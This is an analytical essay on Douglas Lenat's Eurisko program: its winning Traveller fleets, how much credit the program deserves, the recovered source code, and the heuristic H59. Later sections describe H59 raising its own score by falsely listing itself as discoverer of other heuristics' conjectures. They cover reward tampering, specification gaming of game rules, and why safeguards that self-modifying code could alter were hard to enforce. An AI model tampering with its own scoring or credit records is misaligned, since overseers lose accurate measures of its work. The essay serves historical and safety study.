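Late rule changes would still have mattered, because a fleet designed for battles with repairs could be badly suited to battles without them, and some of Housman's smaller proposals would have changed which weapons were worth buying. Lenat reports that he had used about 1,300 hours of computing on Traveller by the time he wrote the paper, which is nearly eight weeks for one machine running day and night. Running several machines at once, as he sometimes did, could have shortened that time.

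### The 1982 fleet

The second tournament took place on a University of Maryland campus over the 4 July weekend of 1982. It again had six single-elimination rounds. Lenat says most of his ships were now very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the slow, heavily armoured ships of 1981. They still carried no large weapons. Experienced players jeered at the fleet's lack of armour, as they had jeered at its small guns the year before.

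It also included a type of attack ship with almost no defences. Eurisko had designed it quickly by applying a heuristic left over from 1981 that favoured nearly extreme solutions. According to Lenat, the presence of these ships made the opponent in the final resign without firing a shot. He does not explain what the ships threatened to do or describe the opponent's fleet, so it is impossible to tell whether resigning was a sound decision.

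No full list of the fleet is known to survive. Pete searched for one without success about 35 years after the contest, and *Note to Self* reports the same result in 2025. The number of ships is also unknown. Lenat describes most of the 1982 ships as completely unarmoured. This conflicts with one contributor's assumption, in the thread about the 1981 tournament, that the second fleet was also made of rocks, because a rock hull gives a ship six points of armour.

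The change from armour to speed makes sense at the new technology level. Agility cost less than at level 12, and armour would have been less reliable if the organisers had adopted any of Housman's proposals for getting through it. Without repairs, a ship also had more reason to avoid being hit.

Pete suggests, while admitting it is a guess, that the fleet carried many lasers and energy weapons and used its speed to force battles at short range. The 1981 evidence counts against this, because heavy armour had already made energy guns useless. By 1982 other contestants knew that armoured rocks could win, and a fleet relying on energy guns would have struggled against anyone who copied that design. Small missile batteries are more likely, though Lenat does not name the weapons.

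### Did Eurisko sink its own ships?

The best-known story about the 1982 fleet is that its damaged ships destroyed themselves to keep the rest of the fleet fast. The story spread partly through Malcolm Gladwell's 2009 article in *The New Yorker*, part of which is copied in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*. Lenat told Gladwell that agility had become one of the criteria for success in battle, and that "if any of our ships got damaged it would sink itself".

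Whether a fleet gained by sinking its own damaged ships depended on how the rules measured the fleet's agility. Suppose a fleet has 90 ships, all with an agility of 6, and a hit on one ship's power plant lowers that ship's agility to 5. If the fleet's rating is the average, it falls to about 5.99, and sinking the damaged ship would be pointless. If the least agile ship sets the rating, the whole fleet's rating falls to 5. Sinking that one ship, about 1% of the fleet, would restore the rating to 6.

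Housman's draft gives no formula, but BE's notes explain why a player might go that far. Fleet agility depended on the ships in both the battle line and the reserve, so moving a damaged ship to the reserve did not solve the problem. The ship also could not recover without repairs.

A slower fleet could suffer in at least two ways. Pete thinks agility helped decide which player chose the range. Housman also proposed "strafing" runs, in which ships could attack the enemy's reserve if their agility was at least two points higher than the enemy fleet's. Since no ship can have an agility above 6, a fleet rated 5 would be safe, but one hit on one ship could lower the fleet's rating to 4 and expose the whole reserve. Strafing is a possible motive only if the organisers adopted it, and nobody has shown that they did.

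Lenat described the trick long before Gladwell's article, in 1983 at the latest. *The Nature of Heuristics II* says that the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed, and that one loophole involved a damaged ship that fired on itself and sank so as not to lower the fleet's agility. The Traveller section of his Eurisko paper does not mention the trick.

One contributor to Pete's 1982 discussion says the published rules have no provision for scuttling ships, and concludes that the tournament must have had special rules or the referee must have allowed it. Pete also thinks a ruling on the day is likely.

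The draft contains a simpler possibility. Housman wanted to let players abandon a damaged ship, which could then not be "used, counted, or recovered" during the battle. An abandoned ship would presumably have stopped counting towards fleet agility, so the player would get the benefit of sinking it without firing on it. If a battle was decided on points, Housman's scoring system charged the full original price for an abandoned ship, as for a destroyed one.

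Lenat may have described abandonment more dramatically, or he may have been describing something that happened only in Eurisko's simulations. The companion paper says that damaged ships in the 1981 fleet swapped places with warships serving as tenders, while the Eurisko paper says the fleet's few specialist ships went unused until the final. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the companion paper mixes tactics from simulated battles with tactics from the tournament.

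The trick is believable if it applied only to ships that had lost agility, since there was a reason to discard those. Sinking a ship after *any* damage, as Lenat described it to Gladwell, would have been wasteful, because a ship that has lost one missile battery is still as fast as before. A loophole of this kind probably did exist, but there is no evidence that it won a battle in Maryland, where Lenat credited the decisive moment to the attack ships.

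### Why did Lenat not return in 1983?

In the Eurisko paper, Lenat gives no hint that he meant to stop. After listing changes that would force a complete redesign for July 1983, he wrote, "We look forward to the new challenge." He also joked that Eurisko's first failure to win might mean it had "arrived."

By August 1984, Lenat was giving a different account. He told Johnson that the organisers had been very unhappy about the second win and had "basically asked us not to compete again". They had said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. Lenat did not want that, so he stayed away.

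The two accounts are consistent if the request came after Lenat had finished the paper. A passage by the writer K. Eric Drexler, which a player reposted in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, dates the warning to 1983, which is late enough. Johnson's article is less clear about the order of events. It could mean that the organisers spoke to Lenat soon after the 1982 final, which would make his cheerful remark about the next contest odd.

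In Johnson's and Drexler's accounts, the organisers threatened to end the contest if Lenat entered *and won*. In a magazine article quoted at the start of the same thread, entering alone would have been enough. Johnson's account is the earliest of the three and comes directly from Lenat.

This account still comes from only one side. Organisers who wanted to keep Lenat out could have refused his entry or banned computer-designed fleets, so a threat to close the whole tournament seems excessive. Someone might have made the remark in frustration rather than as a formal decision. The organisers were already planning to remove drop tanks for 1983, which suggests that they at first expected the contest to continue.

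No statement from the organisers has surfaced to confirm or deny the threat. Pete mentions an interesting forum comment by Loren, probably Loren Wiseman of Game Designers' Workshop, but does not repeat it. Another player in that discussion thought Loren would have been the person to ask.

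## How were the fleets found, and how much did the program contribute?

Eurisko designed fleets, ran simulated battles between them and drew new design rules from the results, while Lenat corrected its work about every 12 hours. He credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%. Sceptics think the program deserves less than that.

### What Lenat put in

Besides units for weapons and damage, the 146 that Lenat typed in included two for activities, playing a game and running a simulation, and three heuristics for managing a simulated battle. H61 checks whether the battle is over, H62 tries to project who will win, and H63 looks for battles that would go on forever. One of their methods is to compare the strength of the two sides as the battle goes on. Eurisko can declare a winner early if one side is always ahead and its lead keeps growing, or a draw if the strengths hardly change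 for several rounds.

Lenat also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Each was fairly fast and moderately armoured, with one spinal mount and some small weapons. So the search began with a fleet similar to those most entrants brought to San Mateo.

He may have supplied other designs. His paper prints the names of all 146 units, including Juggernaut, Missler and Scooter, which sound like ships, though he does not explain them. If Missler was a missile ship and Scooter a small, fast boat, Eurisko started with rough versions of two of the ideas that later won the tournament.

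### The search, step by step

One of the new units, PlayTravellerFleetBattle, had no examples. A general heuristic therefore added a task to the Games agenda, to find some. Lenat made Games the current topic by pointing to it with a cursor, and after a few other tasks Eurisko reached this one. Each example required it to design fleets and then simulate a battle. The process went like this:

1. Eurisko changed an existing fleet, for instance by altering the number of ships, their size or their weapons. At first it made these changes at random.
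2. It used the Traveller rules to limit the changes and to throw out illegal fleets before simulating them.
3. It simulated a battle, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
4. It listed the differences between the winning fleet and the losing one. The two were often similar, and most of the differences lay in the design of particular ships.
5. It wrote many candidate rules, any one of which would have been enough to prefer the winning design.
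6. It tested these rules quickly against the records of earlier battles.
7. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets to separate them. Each fleet followed one of the rules and broke the others.
8. It used the surviving rules to guide later changes.

Suppose the winner had thicker armour, smaller ships and more missiles than the loser. The battle alone cannot show which of these mattered. If an earlier fleet had lost despite having smaller ships, that would count against the rule "use smaller ships". Eurisko could then build one fleet with thicker armour but no extra missiles, and another with extra missiles but no thicker armour, and simulate more battles. (The example is invented, but it follows the procedure Lenat describes.)

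As the search continued, the random changes gave way to patterns. Fleets did better with more ships, more armour and smaller ships. Each new fleet beat the one before it and a few older fleets picked at random. Testing against older fleets was a useful check, because a design can beat its predecessor by exploiting a weakness that other fleets do not share.

Lenat says Eurisko used no new technique for drawing rules from battles. He attributes its apparent power to a good choice of representation, one that suited rules about ship design, and he had largely made that choice himself.

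### Circular victories

Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, so none of the three was best. The program then kept all the candidate rules involved but lowered their worth somewhat, and tried a very different fleet.

Lenat compared this situation to a local maximum. A search that accepts only small improvements can end up at the top of a low hill, where every step leads down even though a higher hill exists elsewhere. Trying a very different fleet was a way to get off that hill.

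Some ships in the final fleet form a circle of this kind. Ordinary warships could not hit a Wasp, but a Queller could destroy one, and ordinary warships could easily destroy a Queller. A player can deal with this by bringing a few ships of each type, as Lenat did in 1981. He does not say whether Eurisko reached that mixture through its handling of circular victories.

### The lifeboat

The idea for the Wasp came from an accident. In one simulated battle, an otherwise awful fleet lost everything except a lifeboat. The lifeboat was so small and agile that the enemy's larger ships could not hit it, so they could never complete their victory. This led to a design rule that every fleet should include one such ship. A very general rule then prompted a search for something that could destroy the lifeboat, and the search eventually produced the ship-killer.

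How much the program contributed depends partly on whether a person or one of its rules picked out the lifeboat as the one useful ship in a bad fleet. A simple program that kept only the winning fleet after each battle could easily have discarded the lifeboat with the rest.

Lenat writes only that the lifeboat's usefulness "was apprehended" after the battle. Elsewhere he says that the program recognised the significance of most of its discoveries and that he recognised the rest, but he does not say which group the lifeboat belonged to. Eurisko had a way to detect that something unusual had happened. Once the lifeboat was alone and nobody could hit it, the strengths of the two sides would have stopped changing, and H63 could have declared a draw. A draw would have been a surprising result for such a weak fleet, and Eurisko's heuristics might have followed it up, but Lenat might equally have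 noticed it himself in the morning.

### "Nearly extreme" solutions

The most general rule the search produced was that the right decision in almost all TCS design problems is a "nearly—but not quite—extreme solution". Lenat gives three examples from the 1981 fleet. The main ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum. They carried one weapon of each small type, where a designer might have chosen none or many. The fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100.

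The rule does not specify which extreme to approach, so Eurisko still had to find that out by simulation. But the rule could greatly shorten the search. If it cuts each of a ship's 50 design choices from ten options to two, the second-lowest and second-highest, the number of possible ships falls from 10^50 to 2^50, or about 10^15. That is still too many to test one by one, and real design choices are less uniform, but the program would have far fewer bad designs to consider.

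The rule fits the main class better than the specialists. The Wasp's agility of 6 was the highest possible, while the Quellers and Cisors had an agility of 0. Money may also explain the total of 96 ships better than the rule does. After the likely discount and the cost of drop tanks, the fleet had about MCr 850 left, too little for another Eurisko, which would have cost more than MCr 10,000.

The rule was useful again in 1982, when it quickly led to the attack ship with almost no defences. This is the best example of the program applying something it had learned under one set of game rules to another. But the rule was about Traveller, and Lenat does not claim that it holds for design in general.

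### Do the figures fit together?

Lenat ran the search on the Xerox 1100, a personal computer built to run LISP. He put the time at roughly 500 hours in the first of his *Nature of Heuristics* papers, and later, in 1983, gave the total as 1,300 processor hours. According to Johnson, the program found the 1981 fleet after weeks of work and about 10,000 battles.

The 500 hours are plausible for the first tournament. A summary of Lenat's work quoted in *Rules and Game Conventions* places the task in June 1981, and Lenat typed in the energy gun on 4 June, about 30 days before the contest. One machine running 12 hours a night could have provided 360 hours by then, and a second machine on some nights could have brought the total to 500.

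The number of battles is harder to accept, as these calculations show:

| Average length of a battle | Time needed for 10,000 battles | Battles possible in 500 hours | Battles possible in 1,300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 333 hours | 15,000 | 39,000 |
| 3 minutes | 500 hours | 10,000 | 26,000 |
| 8 minutes | 1,333 hours | 3,750 | 9,750 |
| 16 minutes | 2,667 hours | 1,875 | 4,875 |
| 30 minutes | 5,000 hours | 1,000 | 2,600 |

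Fitting 10,000 battles into 500 hours would require an average of three minutes per battle, near the bottom of the range, and leave no time for designing fleets or testing rules. The total fits better with 1,300 hours, which would allow almost eight minutes per battle. Johnson may have applied a figure for the whole project to the first tournament. A few thousand battles is a safer estimate for the 1981 fleet.

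If both totals for processor time are right, Eurisko spent another 800 hours on Traveller after the first count, more than it had spent before. Lenat would have needed about five machines running day and night to fit that into the last week before the second tournament, in 1982. Some of the time may have gone on experiments unrelated to the new fleet. But it is not obvious that the heuristics from 1981 meant the second search needed little processor time.

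### What did Lenat do each morning?

Lenat usually left Eurisko running overnight and read the results in the morning, after about 12 hours of machine time. He removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked".

At that rate, 500 hours of computing would have given him about 40 chances to intervene. Between reviews, a single machine could have simulated from 24 long battles to 360 short ones. Even 40 reviews could matter, because design rules guided all the later changes, so removing one bad rule could affect hundreds of battles.

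Lenat told Johnson that he had never played Traveller before the tournament and did not think he had even watched anyone play. But he had "talked to people about it", so some of his judgement may have come from players. Neither he nor Johnson says who these people were or what they told him.

He divided the work as follows:

| Lenat's part | Eurisko's part |
|---|---|
| Recognising the significance of some discoveries | Recognising the significance of most discoveries |
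| Occasionally spotting flawed design rules | Producing all the innovative designs and design rules |
| Saving the time that those flaws would have wasted | Correcting the flaws eventually, if left alone |

If the program produced every innovative design and recognised most of them, Lenat's 60/40 split in his own favour seems to give it too little credit. He does not explain how he reached the figure, but he probably gave a lot of weight to the time he saved, and perhaps to the units and the starting fleet. The split was a rough judgement about "the win", apparently the one in 1981, and he gave no separate split for 1982.

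Lenat thought the more important point was that neither he nor the program could have won alone. He is probably right about himself, since he did not know the game and could not have worked through thousands of battles by hand. His claim about Eurisko is less certain. He could have tested it by running the program from the same starting fleet without removing or rewarding anything, but he reports no such run. He himself thought Eurisko would eventually have corrected the flawed rules, which suggests that it might have reached a similar fleet given enough time.

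Lenat's habit of rewarding rules he understood also makes the program harder to judge. If Eurisko found good rules that looked strange to him, he may have deleted them. The rules that survived were the ones that did well in the simulator and that he approved of.

### Would a simpler search have worked?

One player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* calls the work a fairly trivial computing exercise. This player argues that Eurisko kept adjusting fleets for a poorly tested game, with repeated help from its programmer, until it found where the rules broke down. Another player replies that if it had been trivial in 1981, other competitors would have done it. A third thinks it is still far from trivial, because deciding which ships to put in the battle line is hard, even though calculating damage is easy.

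Lenat argued against a simpler search because there were so many possible fleets that neither a systematic search nor random sampling was likely to succeed. That is convincing for those two methods, but a program could also use hill climbing. It would start with one fleet, make a small change, keep the change if the new fleet wins, and repeat. This does not require visiting most of the possible designs.

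A huge number of possible designs does not rule out hill climbing. Suppose that every ship in the fleet is the same, and that the design involves 50 choices with ten options each. There are then 10^50 possible ships, but only 50 × 9 = 450 ways to change one choice. At three minutes per battle, a program could try all 450 changes once in less than a day, or about 22 times in 500 hours. This estimate is optimistic, because luck affects battles and a designer who adds armour must usually remove something else.

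Lenat's description also suggests that the path to the main ship was fairly smooth, and hill climbing works well on such a path. The designs gradually traded agility for armour and lost their big weapons, and each fleet beat the one before.

Lenat had some evidence against the view that hill climbing alone could have found the fleets. Eurisko contained hill climbing and other very general methods as heuristics, and he reports that few of them had ever produced a useful result, so their Worths were fairly low. But he was describing the program's work in all its subjects. He does not report a test of hill climbing alone against the full program on Traveller, which would settle the question.

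Evidence from human players strengthens the sceptics' case. Housman credited rocks with the 1981 wins, and the San Mateo runner-up had a fleet similar to Lenat's. *Hobby Pages* (2025) argues that the runner-up's fleet, which had no specialist ships, would also have beaten all the conventional ones. If so, a good player could find the main design without Eurisko. But none of these players is known to have found the complete set, which included an unhittable ship and another that could destroy such a ship.

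However, computing power alone did not guarantee the right answer, as the designers' linear programming had shown. That method assumes that each extra unit of something adds a fixed amount to the result, which is not true of Traveller's battles. One more point of armour may do little, or it may be very valuable because it makes a ship immune to a weapon. Doubling the number of ships can more than double a fleet's strength. Simulated battles capture these effects, so simulation may have mattered more than Eurisko's ability to write heuristics.

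A simpler program with a good simulator could probably have found the armoured missile ships, though perhaps not in a month on the machines of 1981. The lifeboat is more likely to have required something beyond hill climbing, but Lenat leaves the credit for that discovery unclear.

### What could other researchers check?

Other researchers could check very little at the time, because Lenat never published Eurisko's code. His paper lists the 146 Traveller units but prints only two in full, and it does not include the simulator or a log of the search. There is no known independent run from those years. Barbara Hayes-Roth's *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (1983), held by Stanford's library, assesses the project in three pages, which would be very short for a report on an attempt to repeat the work.

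Lenat had already faced criticism over AM. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna used AM as their example in arguing that researchers too often built large, impressive programs without stating clearly what made them work. Lenat had described AM's control structure as very simple, saying that it took the top task from the agenda and tried to carry it out. Ritchie and Hanna compared such claims with the details in his thesis and found that the two did not match well. Much of the important work seemed to happen inside procedures he had not fully explained.

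The wording of AM's heuristics shows the problem. One applies when two expressions are "structurally similar", but a reader who wants to rebuild the program needs to know exactly how similar they have to be. Another gives priority to concepts the user has recently mentioned, so a user could steer AM without directly telling it what to discover.

The critique was about AM, so it does not show that Lenat misreported the Traveller work, but it does give a reason for caution. Eurisko was more complicated than AM, and Lenat's account of the fleet search is much shorter than his thesis on AM. Steps such as "frame many different general rules" could have involved a lot of code or human help that the account does not describe.

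Lenat and a colleague, John Seely Brown, replied in the same journal that year. Part of their reply repeated Lenat's 1983 explanation that AM worked by making small changes to pieces of LISP code, and that many of the changes produced sensible mathematical concepts because LISP is so closely related to mathematics. This was a substantial concession, because it gave LISP much of the credit for AM's discoveries, but it did not supply the missing details of the program.

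Lenat's strongest reply on Traveller was that Eurisko's fleet won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. One victory might have come from luck or a single loophole, but a second under different rules makes luck a poor explanation. The wins still don't show how much Lenat contributed and how much the program did, because he took part in both years.

### The recovered code

For about 40 years, nobody outside Lenat's circle could inspect Eurisko. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame describes how that changed in November 2023. White_Flame had noticed that Lenat's thesis told readers where to find AM on a Stanford computer and which files to take if they wanted to "steal" it. A web search for the file names led to SAILDART, an online archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. Lenat's directories there contained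 AM, Eurisko and some files related to Traveller.

The archive kept these files behind a password until Lenat's death in 2023. When people asked him for the programs in later decades, he said he had not kept a copy. He may have forgotten the old files on a laboratory computer, or not thought of them as his own copy, so the discovery does not prove that he was being evasive. But he had been far more protective of Eurisko than of AM, and White_Flame notes that his papers on the programs avoided technical details.

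The finder posted AM's files separately, as *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. AM ran on a PDP-10, a large shared computer, under a 1975 version of a LISP system called Interlisp. Eurisko also used Interlisp, which made it easier to revive because the Medley Interlisp Project maintains a version for modern computers. A user called seveno4 soon got Eurisko running in Medley with almost no changes.

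Anyone can now run Lenat's recovered program. The instructions posted with it are to install Medley, compile and load one file, and start Eurisko, with an optional setting from 0 to 100 for how much it prints. They do not mention Traveller.

A working copy proves that Eurisko existed, which some had doubted. It also lets researchers compare Lenat's descriptions with the code, which Ritchie and Hanna could not do as easily for AM. But the copy lacks the Traveller material, so researchers cannot use it to see how the program designed a fleet.

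### Do the Traveller units and simulator survive?

White_Flame found Traveller files in the SAILDART archive, but nobody has publicly confirmed that they include program code. One surviving file is Housman's draft of the rule changes, which is ordinary text. Lenat ran the fleet search on Xerox personal computers, while SAILDART preserves files from a different machine, so he may never have copied the finished units to that machine.

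His paper gives the exact names of all 146 units, so a researcher can search the files for PlayTravellerFleetBattle or EnergyGunAttackInfo. If the definitions of these units turn up, the simulator may be nearby in the files.

A late copy of the units would be especially valuable. Researchers could use the MyCreator slots and recorded creation times to see whether Lenat typed in the ship Missler and what created the lifeboat rule. They would have to interpret the slots carefully, because one heuristic, H59, came to add its own name to records of other heuristics' discoveries. The slots also would not record every rule that Lenat deleted, but they would still be better evidence than a percentage he estimated afterwards.

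### Has anyone reproduced a fleet?

As of October 2026, no one is known to have designed a winning Traveller fleet with the recovered code or reproduced the 1981 search by another method. Players have rebuilt individual ships by hand, which can show whether a design was legal but not how Eurisko found it. In the forum thread started by collins355, one member considered moving the code to Common Lisp, a more widely used form of Lisp, but concluded that even a compatibility layer for the old code would be difficult to write.

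A new attempt would need a program that checks designs against the 1981 rules, a battle simulator that can make sensible decisions about the line and the reserve, and some typical opponents, but it would not need Eurisko. The surviving list of the 1981 fleet would provide a target. There is no target for 1982 because the list of the second fleet is still missing.

The most useful experiment would start three searches from the same 20 giant ships. The first would only make random changes and keep the winners, the second would also learn design rules, and the third would add a person who reviewed those rules after every 12 hours of 1981 computing time. If the first search found armoured missile ships within a few thousand battles, Eurisko's heuristics were probably unnecessary for the main design. If only the third found them, the 60% of the credit that Lenat gave himself would look low.

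## How did one heuristic raise its own worth?

H59 raised its Worth by taking credit for other heuristics' conjectures. Whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its name to the list of discoverers. Lenat describes the rule in one paragraph of his 1983 paper, in the part about Eurisko's experiments on its own heuristics.

H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko synthesized, and its Worth soon reached 999, one point below the maximum. Lenat was excited, but when he examined the rule, he could not see what was so good about it. He understood it only after closely watching what it did while the program ran.

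He gives no date for H59. If heuristics were numbered in the order they entered the program, it probably appeared in the spring of 1981. A log that Lenat (1981) saved of Eurisko's run on 20 March has numbered heuristics only up to H12, and H61 to H63 are the three he added for Traveller, which he was working on by early June. This is a weak clue, because the machine-made heuristics in the log have names like H1-5, for the fifth variant of H1. Either the naming system changed soon afterwards or Lenat numbered H59 himself.

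### Johnson's version

Johnson told the story slightly differently in 1984, without giving the rule's name or its final score. In his version, Lenat noticed during one run that the Worth of a new heuristic kept rising. The heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots. Johnson adds that the heuristic did nothing useful.

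The difference between Lenat's "conjectures" and Johnson's "concepts" is smaller than it looks, because in the March log Eurisko stored each conjecture as a unit with its own Worth. A search through the new units would therefore have found conjectures too.

Lenat's and Johnson's accounts also differ in more important ways. Lenat's H59 acted when a conjecture appeared, while Johnson's rule searched for valuable units that already existed. Lenat also says that H59 became *one* of the discoverers, which implies that the real ones stayed on the list. The energy gun's MyCreator slot holds a single name. If that slot could hold only one, the rule Johnson describes would have erased the true creator. Lenat's account is the better guide because he found the fault himself and published first.

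### How Eurisko recorded credit

Lenat does not explain in his paper how a heuristic got onto the list of discoverers. But in the March log, which comes from an earlier version of the program, many tasks list the heuristics that should receive credit for the result.

H1 looks for actions that occasionally give valuable results but give poor ones more than four times in five, and proposes narrower versions of them. Early in the run, H1 met its own condition. It recorded a conjecture that specialised versions of itself might be useful and added a task to find some, with the note "CreditTo H1". Another heuristic, H3, chose a slot to change, and the next task had the note "CreditTo H3 H1". Both heuristics had contributed, so a safeguard that allowed only one name per discovery would have removed deserved credit as well as false claims.

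H1's code wrote the first note. An instruction in one of H1's slots created the task and attached the name H1, without checking that name against the heuristic that was running.

The name could also change by accident. Eurisko made variants of H1 by copying the unit and altering one slot, often at random. A copy normally credited itself, but the altered slot in H1-2 still contained the name H1. When H1 and five of its copies later made the same conjecture, the follow-up task from H1-2 credited H1. That task must have come from H1-2, because it used an altered word that only H1-2 had. A later variant, H1-11, had code that credited H1-2.

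These bookkeeping errors were harmless, and none involved a rule that recorded itself as the source of other rules' work. But they show how H59 could have arisen through a simple process, since the names in the credit record were ordinary data that a small random change to a rule could alter.

### How much was a false name worth?

Lenat gives no formula for updating Worth, but the March log suggests that it rose in small steps. H1's Worth was 705 in one task and 707 eight tasks later, after Eurisko had made two new units with H1 on the credit list. If each find added one point, a heuristic that started at 700 would need about 300 finds to reach 999. An ordinary heuristic might never make that many good finds, but one that took credit for every heuristic's finds could reach 999 quickly.

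Suppose, for example, that a heuristic gains 10 points for each highly rated conjecture it is credited with discovering and loses 10 for each poor one. Heuristics A, B and C make all the conjectures, and H59 only adds its name to the good ones. All four start with 500 points.

| Heuristic | Good conjectures with its name | Poor conjectures with its name | Worth if every discoverer gains 10 | Worth if discoverers share the 10 |
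|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 570 | 510 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 520 | 420 |
| C | 18 | 25 | 430 | 340 |
| H59 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 750 |

H59 gains from the successes of all the other heuristics and loses nothing from their failures. Sharing the points slows its rise but leaves it in first place, and the heuristics that made the discoveries lose points as a result. Neither way of assigning points works unless something checks which heuristic made the discovery.

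A heuristic credited only with its own work could be deleted if the results were poor. In the March log, a heuristic called H2 ran after any task that had created new units. It searched the credit lists for heuristics whose products had never been used and deleted any whose Worth was 175 or less. Before each deletion it ran a set of "hindsight" rules, presumably so that Eurisko could learn from the mistake. H2 was unlikely to delete a heuristic that added its name only to highly rated conjectures.

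A high Worth also affected what Eurisko did next. In the log, a task's priority was often the average of the Worth of the unit to be studied and the Worth of the heuristic that proposed the study. The task of finding examples of one new unit with a Worth of 26 got a priority of 363, the average of 26 and 700. If H1 had proposed a task about H59 in this way, its priority would have been about 850, compared with about 700 for a task about a typical heuristic. According to Lenat's paper, when several heuristics applied to a task, Eurisko preferred to run those with a higher Worth, other things being equal. A false score could therefore divert computing time to a useless rule.

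H1 set the Worth of each conjecture it made, using a formula in which H1's own Worth counted for a quarter. Raising H1's Worth from 700 to 999 would therefore have added about 75 points to the Worth of every conjecture it made, although the conjectures would have been no better.

The recovered source code might contain the actual formula. White_Flame's account of the discovery mentions neither H59 nor the scoring code, so it is unclear whether either survives. Researchers could search the code for two terms from the logs, "CreditTo", the label on the notes, and "Creditors", the function that H2 used to look up the names.

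### Why was H59 hard to stop?

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent. Eurisko's heuristics had full access to the program's code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he added.

Lenat could have written a heuristic that removed another heuristic's name from the list of discoverers unless it had worked on the task. But this safeguard would have been a unit like any other, so another heuristic could have narrowed its condition, lowered its Worth or deleted it. This could have happened without a plan, because Eurisko already made random changes to its own units. If one of those changes had disabled the safeguard, heuristics like H59 would have started gaining points again.

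Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, retreating from the idea that everything in Eurisko should be open to change. He had also argued against separating rules about rules from ordinary rules, because the same heuristic could work on both. Eurisko had made that distinction anyway, mainly for what Lenat calls aesthetic reasons, and had kept it because heuristics that worked on both usually took much longer to run on rules than on concepts. But Eurisko's category only described what the rules did and, unlike Lenat's protected level, did not limit what they could change.

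Eurisko could not improve the protected code, but this was probably a small loss, since its attempts to rewrite its own control structure had always caused bugs.

### What would the protected code prevent?

The answer depends on what Lenat put in it, which he does not say. Protecting the formula for Worth would not have been enough, because H59 changed the list of names that the formula used and never had to touch the formula itself.

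| If the protected code controlled | A heuristic could no longer | It could still |
|---|---|---|
| The formula for Worth | Change how many points a discovery earns | Add its name to other heuristics' discoveries |
| The list of discoverers as well | Claim a discovery it had no part in | Give its own conjectures inflated ratings |
| The ratings of conjectures as well | Inflate those ratings directly | Flood the program with copies of one good conjecture |

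The protected code could have controlled the list of discoverers by recording which heuristic was running whenever Eurisko created a unit. This would have stopped H59 as Lenat describes it. It might not have stopped a heuristic that made a trivial change to another heuristic's conjecture and was then correctly credited with creating the new version.

Copies had already caused trouble by March 1981. In a log that Lenat (1981) saved four days after the first, Eurisko made the same conjecture about H5 six times in a row, almost certainly because H1 and several of its variants had each made it. The program treated the repeats as extra reasons to study H5. It counted 16 reasons and gave the task of studying H5 a priority of 1000. A similar task that rested on one of the six conjectures had a priority of 709.

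None of the heuristics in that case needed to make a false claim, because each had produced its conjecture and a perfect record of authorship would have confirmed it. The protected code would also have had to treat six copies of an argument as no stronger than one. Lenat doesn't report whether problems of this kind continued after he introduced the protected code.

### Other faults in the program

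Lenat describes a second fault as even stranger. During what he calls an ill-advised experiment, Eurisko produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and the problem ended when Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to delete.

Lenat was right to call this lucky. If Eurisko had deleted the heuristics in a random order, on average half of the others would have been deleted before the dangerous one. The rule had some basis, because most machine-made heuristics were poor. But it applied to the whole class, while H2 used the record of each heuristic separately. A protected scoring system would not have helped here unless it also limited what heuristics could delete.

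Johnson reports another kind of fault, in which a mutant heuristic did little except cause itself to run again, creating an infinite loop. Eurisko had some defence against loops, because it recorded how much time and memory each function normally used and could detect when one was taking far too long. This check would not have caught H59, because the only unusual thing about H59 was how successful it seemed.

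Eurisko could catch some bad heuristics without help. In one case it loosened the first relevance test of a heuristic called H12 by changing an "and" to an "or". The new version passed this quick test much more often, but it passed the slower, stricter test no more often than before. Eurisko detected the mistake, deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented it. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these new heuristics were likely to be wrong or too extreme, so the program gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. One of them and a variant of another became permanent.

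Eurisko had two tests to compare for H12, but for H59 Lenat mentions only the score, and the heuristic had corrupted the evidence that score was based on.

A fault in Eurisko's work on LISP was also hard to prevent. LISP has two tests of equality. EQ, the faster one, checks whether two things are the same object in memory, while EQUAL checks whether their contents match. One of Eurisko's heuristics was that if a faster function can *often* replace another, the program should make the replacement *wherever possible*. Eurisko applied this to its own code and replaced EQUAL with EQ. Some of the replacements were improvements, but most were bugs.

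Eurisko then defined the class of atoms, LISP's indivisible items, by studying the difference between the two tests. With that concept, it could damage its own environment by overwriting data attached to atoms, which Lenat says was hard to prevent. He had run into the same difficulty with H59, since a program that could change its own code could also break the parts it depended on.

### H59 and the fleets

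H59 and the Traveller fleets are different kinds of cases, though people often tell their stories together. The fleets are an example of specification gaming, which means meeting the stated rules or score while defeating what their author intended. The game's designers wanted battles between plausible navies, and Eurisko's fleets won by exploiting gaps in the rules. H59 is an example of reward tampering, which means raising a score by interfering with the process that computes it.

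One way to tell them apart is to imagine a recount. A referee checking the results at San Mateo would still have found that Eurisko's fleet won, but if Lenat had recalculated Worth using only the true discoverers, H59 would have lost all the points it had gained from other heuristics' finds.

The two cases also went against different people's intentions. The fleets did what Lenat wanted, since he was trying to win the tournament and did not claim to have learned much about real naval warfare. H59 worked against Lenat's own aims, because he needed Worth to measure how useful each heuristic was.

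A heuristic with full access to the code could in principle have tampered with the Traveller work too, by changing the battle simulator so that a weak fleet always won. But that fleet would then have lost in San Mateo, because no heuristic could alter the results of a tournament that other people ran. H59 never had to pass an outside test like that.

### Was it cheating?

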